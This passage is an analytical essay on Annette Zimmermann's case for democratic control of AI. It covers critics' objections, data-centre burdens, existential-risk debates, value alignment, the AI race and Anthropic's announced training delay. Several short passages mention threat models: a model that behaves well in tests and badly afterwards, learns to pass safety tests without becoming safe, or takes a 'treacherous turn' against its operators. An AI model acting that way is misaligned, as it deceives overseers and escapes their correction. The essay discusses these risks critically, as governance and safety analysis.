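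A contract is a better place to start than the general direction of AI, because it has a date, a price and an official who can refuse to sign it. The weak point is the intermediaries. Nobody elects them, and Zimmermann says they do not need to be politically neutral or technically expert. A newspaper editor who decides which contract to investigate is also setting the agenda. Many newsrooms also lack the staff for such work, as Zimmermann acknowledges, so a dull but important contract may get no attention.

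### The objections

One of the two general doubts the Publix essay answers is that democracies decide badly because they are slow, polarized and easily misled. Zimmermann accepts much of this but replies that control by corporate boards and tech elites is worse, and that the failures are a reason to repair democratic institutions. The reply leaves out a third possibility, expert regulators who answer to an elected legislature. Someone who distrusts both corporate boards and public meetings could prefer such regulators.

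The other doubt is that democratic control is impossible. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) concludes that the control of large AI systems "can hardly be democratized" because of the technical, organizational and energy demands of building them. It repeats a comparison of such systems to nuclear power, which only powerful central bodies can operate. But people can reject a technology without being able to operate it, as Austria's voters did with a nuclear reactor. The comparison is therefore a reason to doubt that communities can build their own large models, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the public can decide where companies' models are used. Zimmermann adds that fatalism can be self-fulfilling, since power stays where it is if the public does nothing. That is true, but it doesn't show that public pressure would succeed.

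Zimmermann, Andrew Zeppa, Srijan Pandey and Kenneth Diao respond to the sceptics more systematically in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025). They identify eight "traps", which are arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. Refuting these arguments does not rule out good ones, and the paper concludes that democratizing AI "may well have drawbacks" but that people should not dismiss it too early or for bad reasons.

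In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) gives five objections to the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

Himmelreich first argues that the demand rests on weak grounds because it does not answer any real need for legitimation. This directly challenges the idea of a legitimacy deficit. The argument seems right about many commercial products, which people can choose not to use. It is much less convincing when a system helps decide who goes to prison or who receives benefits, because that kind of power needs justification whether or not software is involved.

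Himmelreich also considers the demand redundant because it overlaps with existing governance structures. Legislatures, courts and regulators can already act on AI, but they may not act in time. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set limits on COMPAS only after judges had begun to cite its scores. San Francisco's ordinance suggests how both sides could be partly right. The city needed a new rule about when to ask the public, but an existing body was able to pass it.

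Participation also takes time and money, which Himmelreich thinks leads to injustices. If a city used 50 automated systems and held three evening meetings about each, a resident who wanted a say in all of them would have to give up 150 evenings. A paid lobbyist could do that but a nurse on night shifts could not, so the meetings might give the most influence to people who already have plenty. Zimmermann's intermediaries reduce this burden, because one reporter can read a contract on behalf of thousands of people. But they don't remove it, and the objection still applies to any plan to involve the public in everything.

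Himmelreich's fourth charge is that popular participation is morally short-sighted, because it overlooks some problems and creates others. The exam protests of 2020 may be an example. Pupils whose grades the model had lowered had good reason to protest, but the year groups who would later compete with them had little reason to notice. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley shares the concern about concentrated power but has a related worry, that some complaints about "undemocratic" AI would let a majority impose its values on everyone else. This criticism of Zimmermann is weaker for police software, which residents cannot opt out of, than for tools that people choose for themselves. For example, a majority that dislikes AI-generated art has little claim to stop other people from making it.

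Last, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. If over-policing distorts crime records, a vote on the software does not change the policing. Zimmermann agrees that the causes lie outside the software, and the 2020 essay calls a change in the democratic agenda only a "prerequisite" for tackling algorithmic injustice. But unequal power outside the software also affects participation. If a company holds the data, knows how the model works and drafts the options, residents may just approve a choice that others have already made. A consultation can then make an unjust arrangement look legitimate without changing it.

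Participation can also work well and still approve an unjust system. In their 2020 essay, Zimmermann and colleagues say that some systems perhaps should not be deployed at all, "no matter how much we can optimize them". Suppose a city debates predictive policing openly, hears from the neighbourhoods under the heaviest surveillance and votes for it anyway. The procedure would be fair, but by the essay's account the software would still reproduce an injustice. Constitutional rights could block some decisions like this, but judges would then be making them instead of voters. An appeal to democratic control cannot settle the matter, because the majority has already exercised it.

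Himmelreich instead proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, without adding broad public participation. This is closer to Zimmermann's call for institutional reform than his paper's title suggests, but the two still disagree about how often ordinary citizens should take part. Himmelreich has the better case on routine decisions, which an accountable agency can handle more efficiently. But whether to bring AI into an area such as sentencing is a rare decision that affects many people and depends more on values than on technical detail, so Zimmermann's case is stronger there.

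### Which public

Austria could refuse its reactor because it stood on Austrian soil, but AI often affects people who have no vote where the decision is made. Zimmermann's example in the PBS Wisconsin interview is Google's data-centre project in Uruguay, which drew protests during the country's worst drought in about 75 years. Data centres can need large amounts of water for cooling, and Zimmermann says that American companies would be the first to benefit while local people bore the burden.

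The interview contains two views about who counts. One is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. The other is that elected officials must protect everyone they govern, including those who disagree with them. Within one country, the two views usually cover much the same people, but in the Uruguayan case they don't. American officials govern the company but not the residents who need the water. Uruguay's government can refuse a permit, but it has no say in how much computing power the company wants, and the company can invest in another country instead.

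Zimmermann sees some advantage in building data centres in Wisconsin instead, because the country that gains most from AI would then bear more of the environmental harm. The cooler climate also reduces the need for cooling. But Zimmermann does not think that moving the data centres removes the ethical problem.

The difficulty is smaller when a decision mostly affects one electorate. When Hesse buys police software, most of the people it affects live in Hesse, and the state's voters can vote against the government that signed the contract. When a company releases a general-purpose model worldwide, it affects people in almost every country, and no electorate includes them all. Zimmermann's principle seems to call for international decision-making in such cases, which would be much harder to set up than a local procurement rule. Voters in one country could restrict the release at home, but they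 would be deciding partly for people abroad who might want the model.

Local control also raises the question of who gets to take part. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* (2024) argues that community-based work can bring in local knowledge and make AI less harmful, but that it requires a better understanding of who participates. Some of the people with most at stake, such as prisoners, children and many immigrants, cannot vote even where they live, though officials may use automated systems on them. In the 2020 interview, Zimmermann says that collective decisions should give priority in some form to the interests and voices of structurally disadvantaged groups. An ordinary majority vote does not do that, so a city following this advice would need a further measure, such as reserving seats on an oversight board for people on whom such systems have been used.

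## Existential risk, value alignment and the AI race

Zimmermann has mostly treated existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, as a distraction. Yet the decision to take that risk could have been Zimmermann's best example of a choice that a few people should not make for everyone else, because a system that escaped human control could affect everyone alive, including people who have never used a computer.

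### What Zimmermann has said about it

The earliest and mildest remark is in *AI Ethics: Seven Traps*, which Zimmermann and Zevenbergen published on the blog Freedom to Tinker in March 2019. They call it "an important task" to work out which principles should guide strong AI, meaning future systems far more sophisticated than any that existed then. They add that weak AI, such as scoring software, already needs ethical limits.

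In their 2020 Boston Review essay, Zimmermann and colleagues call fears about strong AI "legitimate long-term worries" but say that "placing them center stage distracts" from the ethical questions AI already raises. They write that some people thought strong AI might be only decades away, while weak AI was already changing courts, hiring and public benefits.

Later that year Zimmermann returned to the subject in a post about OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* mentions the hope and fear that the model was a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like abilities across many fields, then turns to bias and misinformation. Zimmermann's essay in Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues' *Philosophers On GPT-3* does the same. It cites OpenAI's finding that the model often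 described women with words like "bubbly" and "naughty", and argues that even a perfect model would produce unjust results in an unjust world. Another contributor, David Chalmers, did ask whether anyone should develop GPT-3 given that it could lead to AGI, which he thought was "probably decades away".

After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Zimmermann turned to the speed of AI deployment. Zimmermann's 2023 keynote at the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society was titled "The Generative AI Deployment Rush: How to Democratize the Politics of Pace" (AIES, *Keynotes and panelists*, 2023). Dardaman (2023), in *Deciding who decides*, reports that Zimmermann asked who can release powerful models unilaterally, and considered regulation, industry self-regulation and new public forums as remedies.

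In the 2025 Publix essay, Zimmermann identifies a different overlooked danger than before, saying that techno-optimists and "doomers" both distract from the risk that citizens will end up "sleepwalking into ceding control of AI entirely" to private companies. re:publica's announcement of Zimmermann's 2026 talk, *#rp26 speaker Annette Zimmermann*, mentions widely dispersed risks but not extinction.

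These texts contain little discussion of the technical arguments about safety. Zimmermann doesn't discuss whether a model could behave well in tests and badly afterwards, or whether its developers could still switch it off, and doesn't estimate how large the risk is. Zimmermann's position is about how much attention existential risk should get and who should have the power to deal with it.

The part of the 2020 argument that relied on strong AI being far away is much less convincing now. According to Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models went in four years from barely producing a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reports similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. The 2020 essay's contrast between strong and weak AI is also less clear, since a single model now does many different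 tasks. This doesn't prove that such models threaten humanity, but the claim that strong AI is far away is no longer a good reason to put that question second. The concern about private control has become more pressing because the companies now control much more capable systems.

Zimmermann claims that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, that it serves the companies that voice it, and that even safe AI would lack legitimacy if a few companies controlled it. These claims need different kinds of support.

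### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its present effects on society, and others read about its benefits.

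The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes a study of people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe but did not stop them worrying about bias or job losses. Whichever headlines they read, they remained much more worried about present problems than about existential ones.

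The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about present harms. They are weaker evidence about Zimmermann's fear, because people can worry about two things at once more easily than an institution can work on both. If a legislative committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends six on extinction, it has four left for benefits software, policing and everything else. The experiments did not measure how legislators, editors or research funders divide their time and money. A study could do this by counting hearings and grants before and after a surge of interest in existential risk, such as the one around Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

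Zimmermann says in the Publix essay that hype and doom misdirect public officials, who then let companies keep the power to decide. This also differs from the claim Hoes and Gilardi tested, since a voter could be very worried about biased software and still never ask who controls it.

Another study suggests that warnings of extinction don't hold the public's attention well enough to distract it from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, a pattern they tested on 1,063 people. Campaigners who want public control of AI therefore have a practical reason to start with immediate harms, as Zimmermann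 does, even if they think extinction is the greater danger.

### The safety side's replies

One of the two main replies from people who worry about existential risk is that the problems overlap, so work on one can help with the other. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, makes this general point and cites Hoes and Gilardi in support. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) likewise treats fairer algorithms and AI safety as connected parts of one subject.

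Algorithmic injustice and existential risk can share a cause, which is that developers measure something other than what they want. This happened with the medical software that used the cost of care as a measure of need. A much more capable system could go wrong in the same way. If its developers reward it for passing safety tests, it may learn to pass the tests without becoming safe. Hurried release is another possible shared cause, since it leaves less time to find either kind of fault. But some remedies address only one of the problems. Better security against model theft doesn't help a defendant with an inflated risk score, for example, and a ban on police facial recognition doesn't make a powerful model easier to control.

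The other reply is that a disaster can deserve priority even if it is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar* makes this case against a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" while AI poses risks today. The worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 8 million lives, and research that cut that chance by a tenth would save 800,000 lives on average.

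That is a strong reason not to dismiss the risk for being speculative, but it is a weaker guide to how much to spend, because nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe or how well the research would work. If the chance is one in a million, the same research saves 800 lives on average, and if the research doesn't work, it saves none. Harms from a benefits system are easier to count and to fix.

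Neither reply addresses who should decide. Existential risk fits Zimmermann's principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, because the risk affects everyone. A company that accepts even a small chance of extinction accepts it for billions of people who never agreed to it. Zimmermann could use the risk as an argument for democratic control, but the essays, a little surprisingly, present it mainly as competing for attention.

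### Whether the warnings serve the companies

The 2020 essay attributes much of the apocalyptic debate to industry leaders and futurists. In the Publix essay, Zimmermann adds that both hype and doom lend themselves to "sales pitches". A warning that a product might end the world could help the company selling it by implying that the product is powerful and that perhaps only the people who built it know enough to manage it. An official who believes this may hand over decisions that belong to the public.

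Zimmermann offers this as a plausible account of how the talk works, but gives no evidence of how often it has changed an official's mind. The account also doesn't cover everyone who gives the warning. Stephen Hawking, whom the 2020 essay names, was a physicist with no AI product to sell. And a warning can be true even when the people giving it profit from it, as when a company that sells smoke alarms warns about house fires.

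A company's willingness to give something up is better evidence of its motives than its statements are. In the abstract of a 2024 talk for the University of Johannesburg, Zimmermann notes that people in the industry who were once hostile to regulation now champion it. A rule that costs every company the same may still suit a large company, which can afford more lawyers than a new rival can. Support for a rule that would make the company lose its lead is harder to explain as marketing.

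### Safe AI that nobody voted for

The claim about legitimacy doesn't depend on either of the others. Zimmermann's objection would apply even if a company built a model that never deceived anyone and never caused an accident, because it concerns who controls the model, not how well it behaves. In the Publix essay, Zimmermann therefore says that the question is "not just how to build safe" AI but how to increase democratic control over it.

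A safety researcher could accept all of this and still put safety first, since people must survive to hold anyone to account. That is reasonable when safety and democratic control conflict, for instance if voters wanted a dangerous model released quickly, but often the two are compatible. A law that required outside testing before release would reduce the danger and also take part of the decision away from the company. How far the two aims conflict depends mostly on whether the public would be more careful than the companies, which Zimmermann does not try to show.

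### Two meanings of value alignment

"Value alignment" is also one of the seven traps that Zimmermann and Zevenbergen describe, but they use the phrase in an unusual sense. A trap is a mistaken belief about ethics that leads people to dismiss ethical reasoning about AI too soon:

- Reductionism: ethics is the same thing as fairness, or as some other single value.
- Simplicity: a checklist can settle whether a system is ethical.
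- Relativism: people disagree about morality, so there is no point in arguing about it.
- Value alignment: there is one right answer, everyone in the organisation must act on it, and disagreement is a sign of failure.
- Dichotomy: a system or a company either is ethical or isn't.
- Myopia: the trade-offs in one setting will be the same in every other.
- Rule of law: ethics can replace law, or good laws make ethics unnecessary.

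The value alignment trap is the opposite error to relativism. Suppose a hospital is choosing software to rank patients for surgery, and some of its doctors want to treat the sickest patients first while others want to treat those who would benefit most. A relativist manager would say that neither side can be right and pick the cheaper software. A manager in the value alignment trap would declare one principle correct and treat the doctors who object as a problem. Zimmermann and Zevenbergen think that argument can rule out some options and show that others are better, even if it never produces a single answer. The hospital could, for example, rule out ranking patients by income and keep debating the other options.

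In AI safety, alignment usually means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values people intend it to have. This is partly a technical problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the values. If a parliament voted unanimously that a benefits chatbot must never turn someone away over a missing document, engineers would still have to make the chatbot follow that rule, including in cases they hadn't tested. Gabriel and Ghazavi mention an extreme version of the problem, the fear that AI might take a "treacherous turn" and act against the people who operate it.

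The 2019 warning about a single right answer therefore applies to the choice of values rather than to technical work on alignment. A developer who gives a model one set of values has to decide what to do about people who reject them. Democratic control also depends on the technical work more than Zimmermann acknowledges, because if engineers cannot make a model follow instructions reliably, it matters little whether a company or a legislature gives the instructions.

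In the Publix essay, Zimmermann also complains that big technology companies call themselves "aligned with democratic values" simply because they operate in countries with democratic procedures. That is a poor argument, since operating in a democracy doesn't make a company democratic. A company could more plausibly argue that it obeys laws passed by elected legislators. But that defense applies only to decisions the law covers, and Zimmermann's complaint is that companies settle the most important questions about AI themselves. Calling a company "aligned" also resembles the dichotomy trap, because it turns a continuing argument about what the company does into a label.

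### The argument from the race

Defenders of big companies' freedom to act often argue, as Zimmermann describes it, that only these companies have the knowledge, money and speed to compete with undemocratic rivals, so the public should let them win the "AI arms race" on its behalf.

In the Publix essay, Zimmermann questions the direction of the AI race, arguing that fear of falling behind has led the European Union into "reactive, short-sighted efforts" to build its own versions of OpenAI or Google, as if copying them were the only option. A country that copies these companies may spend heavily and still leave others to decide the technology's direction. Zimmermann wants journalists and activists to ask who funds the research, who owns the data and "who decides what counts as progress". A government that asked these questions might decide to pay for reliable hospital software instead of a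 larger chatbot.

That is good advice for a country well behind the leaders, but less useful to the leaders. Suppose two companies would both prefer to spend six more months on safety, but each fears the other will use the time to get ahead. Both will hurry, even if neither believes that speed is progress. A better story about innovation won't change this, but a rule enforced on both companies might.

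The usual response is that democracies are too slow to make such a rule. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Zimmermann agrees that democratic institutions are slow, but in the 2023 keynote and the 2024 talk also treats the speed of AI as something for the public to decide. In the abstract of the 2024 talk, Zimmermann says that democratic constituencies must regain control over "deployment pace and scale". A society can therefore try to close the gap by slowing AI or by speeding up its political institutions.

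Political efforts to slow AI work only if officials act in time. One way around this is to require companies to get approval before releasing a model, as drug makers must before selling a drug. Slow officials would then delay the release, whereas they would act too late if companies could release models by default. An approval rule would also delay useful systems, and a national one does not bind developers abroad.

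### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy (StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei also called for laws to slow the most advanced AI (Slashdot 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*).

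Zimmermann does not appear to have commented on the delay, so this paragraph applies Zimmermann's view to it. The delay is the kind of caution that Zimmermann has asked for, and it set the company back against its competitors. But Anthropic chose the safety standard, judged that it had not met that standard and set the length of the delay. Anyone who thought six weeks was too short could not extend it. The abstract of the 2024 talk fits the case closely, although Zimmermann wrote it two years earlier. Companies may now support regulation, but they still decide first and leave citizens and governments to react.

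Holding back a model needs less justification than releasing one, because it exposes other people to less risk. The objection applies whether the company releases a model or holds it back, because it concerns the company's continuing power to decide. People may welcome a decision to hold back a model, but they still have no say over the company's next decision.

Laws of the kind Amodei wants would answer part of this objection, since elected officials would set the limits. They would answer less of it if legislators simply adopted a standard that the companies had drafted. Amodei's own figures also weaken the argument from the race. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Each American company's closest competitors are therefore subject to the same legislature, which could make them all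 pause for six weeks together. That would keep their order the same and use only part of a six-month lead over China, though a much longer pause could use all of it.

The delay also shows that an approach focused on deployment misses risks that arise earlier. A thief can steal a model's weights before the company releases it, and a badly aligned model could do damage while only the company's staff are using it. In the Publix essay, Zimmermann does want the public to have influence "much earlier" than deployment. But to cover a decision like Anthropic's, that influence would have to begin before training, when the public has no product to examine.
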